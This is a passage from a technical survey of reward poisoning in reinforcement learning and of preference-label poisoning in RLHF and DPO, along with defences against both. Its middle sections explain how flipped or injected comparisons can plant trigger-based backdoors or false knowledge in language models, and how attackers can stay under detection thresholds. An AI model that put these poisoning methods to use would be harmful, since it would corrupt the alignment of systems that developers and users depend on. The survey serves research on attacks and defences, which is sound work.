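The attack clearly succeeded in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm. With the random target, the agent departed from the target in only 2 percent of steps, and the attacker changed rewards by an average of 0.10 per step. The other results are less convincing. In CartPole, which has only two actions, the agent still took the wrong one in about a quarter of steps. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the attacker changed rewards by an average of 9 per step when the target was the trained policy. That is almost twice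 the normal reward range, and the agent's actions were still far from the target's. Xu and Singh describe their budgets as limited, but only the Acrobot figures fit that description.

In robot control, it is also hard for the attacker's total change to the rewards to level off. Robots' actions are continuous, and learners such as DDPG explore by adding noise to them, so the agent almost never hits the target action exactly. The attacker then has to alter nearly every reward by a small amount for as long as the noise continues.

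Xu and Singh measured actions during training because deep algorithms don't specify which policy to keep at the end. Their averages include the early steps, before the attack had taken effect, so they may understate how closely the agent eventually followed the target. But the averages cover only the states the agent visited under the attack, and don't show what the final policy would do in other states. In their robot tests, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also checked for a general behaviour, such as running backwards, and not for the right action in each state.

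Another experiment supports leaving the rewards for target actions unchanged. Xu and Singh gave two attackers the same budget in MountainCar, where each altered reward changed by 3 and the changes could average 0.3 per step over training. The first attacker penalised only non-target actions. The second also added 3 to the reward for every target action, so it altered every step and used up its budget after a tenth of the training. The agent then received true rewards for target actions too, and moved away from the target much sooner than under the first attack, where it stayed close to the target long after the budget ran out.

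### A poisoned wireless controller

Applied studies test the same attacks on particular systems. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, a SAC agent controls a simulated radio network that shares a frequency band with licensed users. The direct path between transmitter and receivers is blocked, so the agent must aim the transmitter's antennas and adjust a panel that reflects the signal around the obstacle. It must also keep the transmit power low enough not to disturb the licensed users. Its reward is the total data rate, minus a penalty if it uses the panel's amplifier without enough stored energy.

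The attacker reverses or scales down rewards only when the agent has been doing well. This condition is essential because scaling all rewards by the same factor would not change which policy is best. Suppose the attacker halves rewards whenever their average exceeds 5. A policy that earns 6 per step then appears to earn 3, while one that earns 4 still appears to earn 4, so the agent prefers the worse policy.

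Sign reversal is easy to notice in this system because a data rate can't be negative. A negative reward is possible only when the agent has incurred the energy penalty, which the operator can check. Halved rewards are harder to notice because they look like ordinary rates on a poor channel. The attack assumes inside knowledge, so the study is better evidence about the threat from insiders than from ordinary users of the network.

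### How to read an attack experiment

The size of an attack depends on how much each reward changes as well as on how many steps are altered. In the Hopper test, an attacker who altered 1 percent of rewards changed the average by only 0.25 per step, or 6 percent of the normal range of 4. But each altered reward moved by 25, more than six times that range. Across the eight tasks that Xu, Zeng and Singh tested, single changes were between three and seven times the normal range. An attacker could not make such changes in a system that accepts only ratings from 1 to 5. Xu, Zeng and Singh suggest that an attacker could make smaller changes by altering many more steps and also raising the rewards of target actions, but they did not test this.

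An average over several seeds can hide two very different outcomes. When the attacker altered 1 percent of SAC's rewards in Hopper, the average fell to 2,220 and the reported spread rose to 1,134, compared with 165 at 0.5 percent and 113 at 2 percent. The paper calls these figures variances, but their size suggests they are standard deviations. If so, the attack probably ruined some runs and barely affected others. An attacker with only one attempt could then not count on success, and an owner who trained several agents might notice that their results differed.

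Comparing an attack with untargeted noise shows whether the attacker's strategy matters or any disturbance would do the same harm, but only if the noise is a fair baseline. Xu, Zeng and Singh's baseline adds the same amount to the reward at random times, which cannot change the ranking of policies if all episodes have the same length. It still cut DDPG's result from 9,341 to 6,622 on HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so noise can hinder learning even when the best policy stays the same. Reversing the sign of rewards did less harm there, leaving DDPG at 7,463. If an attacker can alter only 1 percent of steps and flips every reward, the budget runs out near the start of training, so a learner that withstands such a test may still fail against a planned attack.

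The victim's performance without an attack also affects how much an experiment shows. Xu, Zeng and Singh compared their action evasion attack with the attack of Sun and colleagues, using Sun and colleagues' code, on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. The average reward during training fell from 30 to 25 under Sun and colleagues' attack and to 15 under action evasion. But the best policies on this task earn about 120, so the victim learned poorly even without an attack. The attackers could also change a typical reward by up to 1, about eight times the normal range per step. The comparison may rank the two attacks correctly, but it is weak evidence of how either would affect a well-tuned agent.

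Tuning can also favour the attacker. Xu, Zeng and Singh set the size of the changes using the best and worst rewards in each task, and chose for each robot how close an action had to be to count as a match. An attacker who knew nothing about the environment would have to guess these settings. The paper's tests suggest that the attack tolerates a fairly wide range of values, so tuning is a smaller concern than the size of the changes.

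Sun and colleagues; Xu, Zeng and Singh; and Xu and Singh all limit the changes to make their attacks harder to notice, but none of them tested whether a monitor would detect them. In Hopper, a penalty of 25 turns a typical reward of about 3.5 into about −21, which a simple range check would catch. The wireless study, by contrast, included a filter for unusual rewards. An attack that succeeds without a monitor shows that the learner is vulnerable, but the risk to a whole system also depends on what its operator checks.

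## Rewards learned from human comparisons

Helpfulness is hard to express as a formula, but people can say which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a reward. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that gives the preferred responses higher scores. They then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the choices. In both methods, an attacker can reverse labels or add comparisons but cannot write reward values directly.

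### How flipped labels move the reward

Both methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If a share p of the labels comparing A with B favour A, the reward difference that best fits them is ln(p / (1 − p)). When 80 of 100 labels favour A, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. An attacker who flips 20 of those 80 labels lowers the share to 60 percent and the difference to ln 1.5, or about 0.41, a drop of about 70 percent.

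The effect on behaviour also depends on β, which sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference policy. If either method works ideally, the odds of producing A instead of B are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). The table assumes that the reference policy produces both responses equally often.

| Labels flipped, out of 100 | Labels favouring A | Fitted reward difference | A's share of the two responses, β = 1 | A's share, β = 0.1 |
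|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1.39 | 80% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 60 | 0.41 | 60% | 98.3% |
| 30 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 40 | −0.41 | 40% | 1.7% |

With a small β, the first 20 flips hardly change what the model does, and the next 20 reverse it. The reference policy can raise the number of flips needed. If it produces B a thousand times less often than A, then at β = 0.1 about two-thirds of the labels must favour B before the model produces both equally often, which takes 47 flips instead of 30. At β = 1, about 99.9 percent of the labels would have to favour B.

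### Choosing which labels to flip

Real datasets contain many different pairs of responses, and the reward model generalises between them. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies an annotator who can flip labels but not change the texts. The reward model is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from each response. If those features stay fixed during training, the labels affect the fitted weights only through one total per feature, which is the sum over all pairs of the feature's value in the preferred response minus its value in the rejected one.

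An attacker can therefore replace one set of flips with a smaller one that gives the same totals. Suppose the only feature is politeness, and the two responses differ in politeness by 1 in some pairs and by 3 in others. Flipping 10 labels on pairs that differ by 3 then has the same effect as flipping 30 on pairs that differ by 1. Kusaka and colleagues find the smallest set with a linear program, much as an offline attacker does for numerical rewards. The reduction is largest when the dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features.

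The linear program can flip a fraction of a label, which a real annotator can't do. This matters little in a large dataset because, with one label per comparison, the program has an optimal solution with at most as many fractional labels as there are features. An attacker with 100,000 comparisons and 768 features would have to round at most 768 labels.

Yang and colleagues require every label to be either flipped or left alone. They study DPO for log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of features determines the odds between responses. Each comparison pushes the weights, and training ends when the pushes cancel. Yang and colleagues prove that flipping a comparison's label changes its push by β times the feature difference between the two responses, whatever the current weights are. The attacker therefore has to find flips whose combined change makes the pushes cancel exactly at the target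 policy.

Finding a set of flips that produces the required total is hard in general, even though each flip has a simple effect. If the available changes were 3, 5 and 8, the attacker could reach a total of 11 by combining 3 and 8, but no combination would give 12. With many features, deciding whether any set of flips comes close enough to the required total is NP-hard.

Yang and colleagues also give conditions that rule out every attack with at most K flips. One depends on how similar the changes are in direction, measured by the largest cosine between any two of them. In a random set of 401 real comparisons, this cosine was 0.81. If every change had length 1, the total change from ten flips could be no longer than about 9.1. In a set chosen for variety, the cosine was 0.26 and the limit would be 5.8. The condition rules out any target that requires a longer total, but a target within the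 limit may still be unreachable.

Their experiments used comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and a small language model turned each response into 768 features. They flipped a hidden set of labels, calculated the resulting target, and tested whether their algorithms could recover the flips. Both algorithms found all 7 flips among 50 labels. With 10 flips among 401 labels, the faster algorithm did better on the varied set than on the random one.

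These tests are easier than a real attack. The targets were reachable by construction. There were also more features than labels, so the changes are probably linearly independent and ordinary linear algebra would find the only solution. The policy trained on the recovered flips was close to the target, but it stayed about as close when one algorithm's settings were so poor that it missed many of the flips. The experiments therefore support the theory but do not show that an attacker could choose a language model's behaviour.

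### Adding comparisons

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who leaves existing labels alone and adds new comparisons. Their learners penalise large weights, with a strength λ. The attacker has to overcome this penalty, and each added comparison helps only a limited amount, because the learner changes little in response to a comparison it already fits well. If x is the fitted reward difference for the added pair, its contribution is x / (1 + e^x), which never exceeds 0.278. Starting from an empty dataset, the attacker needs about

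λ · D² / 0.278

comparisons. For DPO, D is the distance between the weights of the target policy and those of the reference policy. For RLHF, D is the size of the reward weights that lead to the target.

If both learners use the same features, the reward weights are β times the distance between the policies. With a distance of 10, λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the attacker needs about 360 comparisons against DPO but only 4 against RLHF. DPO takes more comparisons to poison because its penalty applies to the policy's weights, while RLHF's applies to the much smaller reward weights. The usual DPO objective has no such penalty, so DPO may not be harder to poison than RLHF in ordinary training.

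For a learner that already has data, Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound on how many more comparisons DPO requires than RLHF, which increases with the distance between the target and the reference policy. But their lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of existing comparisons, so in the example it gives no information once the dataset has 360 of them. For a dataset of 20,000, the distance would have to exceed about 75 for the bound to be informative. They consider this condition mild because real targets often differ greatly from the reference policy. In an earlier experiment with random poisoning of 10 percent of the data, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found similar damage under DPO and under RLHF with PPO.

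Yang and colleagues cite Nika and colleagues as showing that the attacker must add comparisons in proportion to the size of the dataset. However, only the upper bounds grow this way, and they give a number of comparisons that is enough, which may be more than the attacker needs. For RLHF with 20,000 existing comparisons and reward weights of size 1, the upper bound is about 144,000 added comparisons, or seven times the dataset. Proportional growth is still plausible when the existing labels contradict the target. If a pair has 100 labels split 80–20, the attacker must flip 30 labels or add 60 to reach a tie. With 1,000 labels and the same split, the attacker needs ten times as many.

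The attack used in these proofs adds many copies of a single comparison, so an owner could find them by searching for duplicates. It also assumes that the attacker can write a response whose features differ from another's by any chosen amount. With real text, an attacker could at best approximate that difference.

### What carries over from numerical rewards

An attacker still needs a target policy and a margin. For a learner without a reference policy, Nika and colleagues use the condition of Rakhsha and colleagues that the target must outscore each policy that differs from it in one state. A random policy can't be the single best policy for an agent that only maximises reward. Training with a reference policy does have a random policy as its unique best outcome, so an attacker could also target, for example, a model that mentions a certain product in 30 percent of its answers.

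An attacker who only flips labels is also limited to the responses that annotators compared. If none of them resembles the target behaviour, the attacker may be unable to promote it with any choice of labels.

The attacker can no longer choose reward values freely, because comparisons depend only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the labels nor the resulting policy. DPO also treats each prompt as a separate decision, so an attacker cannot make the model prefer an answer by raising the reward for what follows it. In the two-state example, by contrast, an attacker could make the agent leave A by raising the reward for staying in B.

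The attacker also loses exact control of each state, because a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Yang and colleagues show that, for neural networks, the effect of flipping a preference label depends on the current weights. An attacker can still calculate which flips would make the training updates cancel out at the target, but training may not end there.

### Measured effects on language models

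Early experiments suggested that an attack could work with very little poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) summarises work from 2024 in which poisoning 0.5 percent of the data planted a backdoor through DPO, and flipping 0.3 percent of labels manipulated reward models. The choice of which comparisons to poison was also important. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, poisoning a selected 1 percent of the data scored 3.59 on the paper's measure of damage to one model, while poisoning a random 1 percent scored 0.08.

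The effect of poisoned preference data varies greatly between models. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, altered 3 percent of a preference dataset so that models would mention a chosen name or topic when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Averaged over four such targets, the attack raised the rate of these mentions by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were not reliably safer. The rise was 67 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 12 for the 13-billion-parameter version, but 8 points for the smallest Qwen-2.5 model and 78 for one with 14 billion parameters. All 22 models tested are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the spread shows that a result from one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

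Ordinary users can also poison the feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), attackers who could only give feedback on responses tried to plant false knowledge in a model. When they poisoned 10 percent of 2,000 preference pairs, the planted content appeared in 5 percent of open-ended answers, with an effect of 11 percent on multiple-choice questions. The model's score on a general knowledge test did not change significantly. Supplying a tenth of the feedback would be much harder for a widely used product.

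*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) measured separately whether models learned the poisoned preferences and whether they acted on them. The experiment used DPO to train two models on preference pairs, 10 percent of which were poisoned. Before training, the models gave the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative in 6.5 and 1.3 percent of the poisoned pairs; after training, they did so in 98.7 and 99.6 percent. Both models also improved on a helpfulness benchmark, one by 18 percentage points, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen no problem.

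The attack had only limited success in the text that the models generated for new prompts. According to the paper, this may be because DPO trains a model to rank one response above another, not to produce it. If a model gives the attacker's response a probability of one in a million and the alternative one in a hundred million, it has learned the preference but will almost never produce either response. Anyone who tests a model for poisoning, or claims to have poisoned one, therefore needs to check what it writes as well as how it ranks the training pairs. These experiments used standard training, but developers can instead choose methods designed to tolerate a limited number of flipped labels, such as those in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

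## Defending the learner

A learner can't recognise a well-made attack from its rewards alone, because consistently altered rewards look exactly like the true rewards of a different environment. Every defence therefore depends on something outside the attacker's control, such as a few verified rewards or a limit on how many rounds the attacker can tamper with.

### Restricting access and range

The simplest defence is to keep attackers away from the rewards. If the module that measures rewards signs each one cryptographically, someone who intercepts the connection can't alter a reward unnoticed. Signatures don't help against a user who clicks in bad faith or a simulator that returns false rewards, because the attacker then controls the source of the reward. They also don't help a server in federated learning, which never sees the participants' rewards and can only test or compare what participants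 submit.

Clipping replaces any reward outside the natural range with the nearest value inside it. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use this step to limit corruption that could otherwise be any size. In the two-state example, clipping stops an attacker from reporting −1 for staying. Against a learner with a regret of 1,000, this raises the total change needed to force "always move" over a million steps from at most 2,000 to about 63,000. Clipping does not help against the target "leave A, then stay in B", because that attack needs no rewards outside the range. It rules out attacks that need only a small total change only when the environment's structure makes the target hard to force with rewards inside the range. Clipping leaves clean data unchanged if the range is right, but a range that is too narrow alters real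 rewards.

Spot checks can achieve more if the learner can verify some rewards independently, for instance by confirming purchases with customers. Suppose the learner in the two-armed example, whose arms have means of 0.9 and 0.5, verifies 100 pulls of each arm and then keeps to the arm with the better verified average. By a standard bound, the chance that it picks the worse arm is at most e^(−100 × 0.4²), which is less than one in a million. Altering the other 999,800 rewards doesn't affect its choice. The learner loses about 40 in reward by pulling the worse arm 100 times, and it has to make 200 checks.

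The number of checks grows quickly as the gap shrinks, and a gap of 0.04 instead of 0.4 would require a hundred times as many. In an MDP, the learner also has to reach each state to check rewards there. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues cite a paper on this kind of defence for bandits, *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*.

Designers can also follow Zhang and colleagues' advice to make the gap between good and bad actions large, which raises the largest single change a Q-learner can safely withstand. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises this limit from 0.05 to 0.5 in the two-state example, but this helps only if the attacker's changes don't grow too. If each click now counts as 10 instead of 1, so does each fake click. Potential-based shaping doesn't help, because it leaves the gaps unchanged.

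Lowering the discount factor γ raises the limit here, because the limit is proportional to 1 − γ and the gap stays at 1 for any γ. Reducing γ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the limit from 0.05 to 0.25. But it also makes the agent short-sighted, so that it values a reward ten steps ahead at 0.1 percent of its size instead of 35 percent.

### Learners that tolerate some corruption

If some false rewards will get through, the owner can choose a learner that limits the damage. Ordinary optimistic learners are easy to mislead because they explore mostly in the early episodes. If an attacker corrupts the rewards in those episodes, the learner may abandon a good action and rarely return to it.

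*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantee for this problem in MDPs. In its model, an attacker sets the rewards and transitions in C episodes, and the learner knows neither C nor which episodes these are. In bandits, a cautious learner can try all actions equally often until the evidence against one is overwhelming. This can be too slow in an MDP because, even with only two actions, random choices complete a particular sequence of 20 steps only about once in a million episodes.

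Lykouris and colleagues instead run several learners side by side, some fast and others more tolerant of corruption. The idea comes from bandit problems. If 1,000 rounds are corrupted, a learner that acts in only one of every 1,000 rounds encounters about one corrupted round. It learns slowly, but it can correct the faster learners' mistakes.

Their bound on regret multiplies √T by the amount of corruption, C. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) made corruption a separate term and measured its size instead of counting corrupted episodes. But the new bound still contains C², and the method is computationally inefficient. Wei and colleagues reduced the bound to √T + C with an efficient method. The table compares the bounds for a million episodes, each with a total reward between 0 and 1, ignoring constants, logarithms and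 the size of the environment. A dash means the bound exceeds a million, the most the learner could lose.

| Source | Bound on regret | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | √T + C² | 11,000 | – | – |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

Wei and colleagues take learners that must be given C in advance, run several with different assumed values of C, and balance their regrets. A learner that assumes little corruption does well on clean data but can fail under attack, while one that assumes a lot is safer but learns more slowly. By comparing their results, the method does nearly as well as if it had been given C.

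A short argument shows why such a bound is possible when only the rewards are corrupted. Suppose a learner has a regret of at most √T on the rewards it receives, even if these change arbitrarily. Corruption can lower the best policy's total reward by at most C and raise the learner's by at most C. The learner's regret on the true rewards is therefore at most √T + 2C. Lykouris and colleagues acknowledge that learners of this kind do better than theirs against corrupted rewards unless the corruption level is small.

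Wei and colleagues' bound matches a known lower bound, so later work on tabular problems can improve only constants and logarithmic factors. More progress is possible when states share features, because there Wei and colleagues reach √T + C only with a computationally inefficient method. Their efficient method has a bound of order √((1 + C)T). *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies the simpler case of linear bandits. *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead tries to train a network that learns robustly from the record of rewards it reads after deployment.

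### How much corruption an attacker needs

Suppose an attacker wants the learner to follow a policy that is worse by 0.1 per round for a million rounds. The learner's regret would then be 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000. If the learner guarantees a regret of at most √T + C, the attacker needs

C ≥ 100,000 − √1,000,000 = 99,000,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Against the efficient method for shared features, about 10,000 might be enough.

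The neglected factors can be large. In the tabular learners that Wei and colleagues build on, the bound multiplies the assumed corruption by the number of state-action pairs. With 20 states and five actions, this factor is 100, so the guarantee might rule out the attack only while C is below about 990. The same factor raises the bound even if no attack occurs. With two states and two actions, assuming a corruption of 10,000 raises it by about 40,000. Methods that don't need to know C avoid most of this increase.

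An ordinary learner may adopt the worse policy when the total change to its rewards grows more slowly than T. That total can't be compared directly with the 99,000, because C, as in the earlier work on robust bandits, counts the largest change the attacker has prepared in each round, even if the learner never receives it.

In the two-armed example, an attacker who lowers the first arm's mean from 0.9 to 0.1 must be ready to do so in every round, so C is 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 800,000. Suppose a robust learner has a regret of at most 1,000 in an honest environment with means of 0.1 and 0.5. The attacked environment looks the same to the learner, so it pulls the first arm at most 2,500 times. The attacker changes the rewards by at most 2,000 in total, and the learner loses almost 400,000. Therefore, no learner that performs well on clean data could guarantee a regret of √T + C if C counted only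 changes to the rewards it received.

Robust learning is useful against attackers who can reach only a small share of the rounds. If fake accounts make up 5 percent of a website's users, they can affect at most 50,000 of a million rounds, and each of those rounds adds at most 1 to C. The simple bound then limits the loss to 51,000. Following a policy that is worse by 0.1 per round would lose 100,000, so the attacker cannot make the learner follow one throughout. An attacker who sits between the learner and the environment can reach every round, so the guarantee gives no protection.

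### Corrupted records

In the usual model for recorded data, an attacker can inspect the dataset and replace a share ε of the records with anything. Collecting more data doesn't remove the resulting error. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 records divided equally among 20 features, and the attacker may replace 1 percent of them. By replacing only records for one feature, the attacker can make a fifth of that feature's 5,000 records false. The proportion would be the same in a dataset ten times as large.

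In *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) prove that this kind of error is unavoidable for two players with opposite interests. They measure how far the learned policies are from a Nash equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain by deviating. With d features and H steps, no learner can guarantee an error below the order of Hdε.

The method of Nika and colleagues works backwards from the last step and makes a deliberately low and a deliberately high estimate of each joint action's value. The player who wants a high reward uses an equilibrium strategy for the low estimates, and the opponent uses one for the high estimates. This makes both players cautious about outcomes that the data cover poorly. A single extreme record could distort the estimates under ordinary regression, so the method uses robust regression and widens the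 gap between the low and high estimates to allow for corruption.

The table gives the error that remains no matter how large the dataset is. The last column shows the share of false records at which each bound reaches 10, the highest possible reward in a ten-step game. These shares are calculated for 20 features, ignoring constants.

| Situation | Error from corruption | False records at which the error reaches 10 |
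|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any learner | Hdε | 5% |
| Adequate coverage after the attack, with states and actions intact | H²dε | 0.5% |
| Adequate coverage only before the attack | H²d^(3/2)√ε | about 1 in 800,000 |

Pure reward poisoning leaves the recorded states and actions intact, so it falls under the second row if the original data had adequate coverage. In a two-player game, adequate coverage means that the data include the equilibrium and the outcomes in which either player departs from it, whereas a single agent only needs data about a good policy. An attacker who can also replace states and actions may remove the evidence the learner needs, and the guarantee then becomes almost useless at this size.

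The learner also has to know ε unless the data cover all features well. Setting ε too high makes the learner needlessly cautious on clean data, and setting it too low voids the guarantee. An attacker can also get around the model by changing every record slightly, so that ε is 1. The smallest attack on the simulated vehicle, which changed a typical reward by only about 0.04, did this. Nika and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, so their work doesn't show how much damage either kind of attack would do in practice.

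### Assuming that the rewards come from an attack

A learner that knows how the attacker chooses the changes can partly undo them, even if every reward is false. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume an attacker who makes the smallest Euclidean change to the reward table that lets the target policy outscore every other policy by a margin ε. Let Attack(R, ε) be the table this attacker produces from true rewards R. The agent sees only the altered table R̂ and knows the transitions. It can identify the target policy, because that is the best policy under R̂. It then chooses the policy π that solves

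max over π of min over R of score(π, R), subject to R̂ = Attack(R, ε).

The score is the discounted total reward, scaled to an average per step. The agent considers every set of true rewards that could have led to R̂ and picks the policy with the highest worst-case score.

Exact ties give the attack away. An attacker who changes as little as possible lowers a competing policy only until it trails the target by exactly ε. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the agent needs to examine only policies that differ from the target in one state and trail it by this amount. Let ψ(s, a) be the discounted share of time a policy spends taking action a in state s. The possible true rewards are then

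R = R̂ + Σ α · (ψ of the tied policy − ψ of the target),

where the sum runs over the tied policies and each α is an unknown number that is at least 0. In words, the attack may have taken reward away from what a tied policy does and given it to what the target does. The agent therefore maximises its score under R̂, subject to the condition that

Σ (ψ of the tied policy − ψ of the target) · ψ of the agent ≥ 0

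for each tied policy, where this sum runs over states and actions. This condition ensures that undoing the attack can't lower the agent's score. The problem is a linear program, and its solution is guaranteed to earn at least as much under the true rewards as under the altered ones.

In the two-armed example, the smallest attack with a margin of 0.1 changes the means from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.65 and 0.75. An agent without a defence picks the second arm and earns 0.5. The condition requires the defended agent to pull the first arm at least as often as the second, so it pulls each half the time and earns 0.7 under both the original and the altered rewards. The defence halves the loss from 0.4 to 0.2, which is the limit that Banihashem and colleagues prove for problems in which actions don't affect the next state.

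When actions do affect the next state and a further condition fails, the defended agent can lose more than it would by following the attacker's target policy, depending on the true rewards. It is still guaranteed to earn at least its score under the altered rewards.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent starts in A or B with equal probability and the attacker swaps the rewards to force "always move". The defended agent then stays and moves equally often, and earns an average of 0.5 per step instead of 0.

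Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence on small simulated problems. In a chain of four states, the target policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defended policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. The defence also clearly improved the agent's score in a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid, as long as the agent's assumed limit on the margin was high enough. Adding random noise to the rewards after the attack made the defence weaker because it hid the exact ties. Accepting approximate ties helped with noisy rewards but could make the results worse without noise. Sensitivity to noise is a serious limitation, since most agents have to estimate rewards from noisy data.

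### When the assumed margin is wrong

The agent usually doesn't know the attacker's margin, so it sets an upper limit for it. If the true margin is below this limit, the agent can read it from the smallest margin in the altered table, and the defence works as if the agent had known it. If the true margin is above the limit, the agent sees no sign of an attack and adopts the target policy. In the two-armed example with a limit of 0.2, an attacker can defeat the defence completely by raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.21, which takes only 22 percent more change to the rewards.

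A high limit causes errors on clean data. If the means really are 0.65 and 0.75, an agent with a limit of 0.2 treats the rewards as possibly poisoned and pulls both arms equally often, so it loses 0.05 in reward per round. The agent can't distinguish this case from the attack because the rewards are identical, so the owner has to judge from other evidence how likely an attack is.

If the attacker doesn't minimise the change, the defence can even leave the agent worse off than if it had obeyed the attacker. Suppose there is a third arm with a mean of 0.1, and the attacker reports means of 0.64 for the best arm, 0.75 for the target and 0.65 for the third arm. The third arm trails the target by the smallest margin, so the agent assumes it is the arm the attacker lowered. The agent then splits its pulls between the target and the third arm and averages 0.3 per pull, less than the 0.5 it would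 get by pulling only the target.

### Attackers who react to the defence

An attacker who knows the agent's limit can choose a margin just above it. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) therefore lets the agent learn which defence setting to use. In each round, the agent receives a new reward table that the attacker has altered, picks one of D settings and follows the resulting policy. It then learns how well this policy scored under the true rewards. The attacker sees the agent's choices and how it makes them, and adjusts its margin over time.

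The agent picks its settings with EXP3, a bandit algorithm that tolerates arbitrarily changing rewards. Its regret against the best fixed setting is of order √(T · D · ln D), which is about 770 for D = 20 settings and T = 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. An agent that ignored the altered rewards and used EXP3 to choose directly among the navigation task's 512 policies would have a bound of about 5,650. In the simulations, the first agent's regret levelled off much sooner, while the regret of an agent without a defence and of one with a fixed setting kept growing in proportion to time.

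If the rewards are random rather than chosen by an adversary, the regret can fall to order log T against an attacker with a fixed margin. But for this, the agent must see the full true rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round, which few real systems could provide.

An agent with low regret here can still perform badly, since even the best fixed setting may leave it far below the best policy. If the attacker's margin is higher than every available setting, none of them helps. On clean data, the agent can learn to switch the defence off, so it loses reward only while trying the other settings.

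The agent must also know how the attacker turns a margin into altered rewards. Nika and colleagues prove that if the attacker can switch between two methods, an agent that doesn't know which one is in use can have regret that grows in proportion to T.

### Preparing for the worst feasible attack

McMahan and colleagues' agent lists everything the attacker could do in each situation and chooses the policy that does best against the worst response, so it doesn't have to guess the attacker's method. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other reacts to it.

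Finding even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify what the agent observes. The agent can compute an optimal defence in polynomial time if it sees the true state, rewards take finitely many values, and the task has a fixed number of steps. It starts with the last step, works out the attacker's best response to each action it could take, and chooses the best action given those responses. It then does the same for each earlier step, working backwards.

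McMahan and colleagues tested the defence on a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent had 20 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one while avoiding lava. The attacker could act only in two unmonitored areas. Depending on the kind of attack, the undefended agent's total reward fell from 3 to 0, −100 or −160. The defended agent took a route between the two areas and still earned 3. The defence did not reduce the reward in the absence of an attack here, because this route was as short as any other. If avoiding the areas had taken two extra steps, the agent would have earned only 1.

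None of these tests included altered rewards, which the method is less suited to handle because it maximises the rewards the agent receives after the attack, not the true ones. In the two-state example, suppose an attacker can report a reward of 0 for staying in A but can't alter rewards in B. The defence then makes the agent leave A for B, even though staying would earn it more true reward.

The defence also relies on a correct list of what the attacker can do. If an attacker gains access to a monitored area, the model does not cover the attack, and the agent may expose itself to it. If the list is very long, even the best defence may perform badly. McMahan and colleagues therefore call for better detection to reduce what attackers can do unnoticed.

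### Games with mixed interests

Very little research covers defending players whose interests are neither identical nor opposed. The offline method for zero-sum games relies on a single value that both players can estimate from opposite sides. In other games, different equilibria can give the players different rewards, so accurate estimates alone don't determine what each player should do.

McMahan and colleagues note that their results extend to several victims when treated as one agent with a joint policy. The victims may then have to coordinate their random choices. A single owner can arrange this for a team of robots, but competing companies might not accept it.

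Giving each player a robust learner doesn't solve the problem either. The designer who steers players of a repeated game prepares a new table of losses before every round. By the measure that Wei and colleagues use, the corruption therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even though the players rarely receive altered losses. Each player's rewards and transitions also change as the other players learn, much as they would under an attack. A guarantee that counts these changes as corruption may be useless even without an attack.
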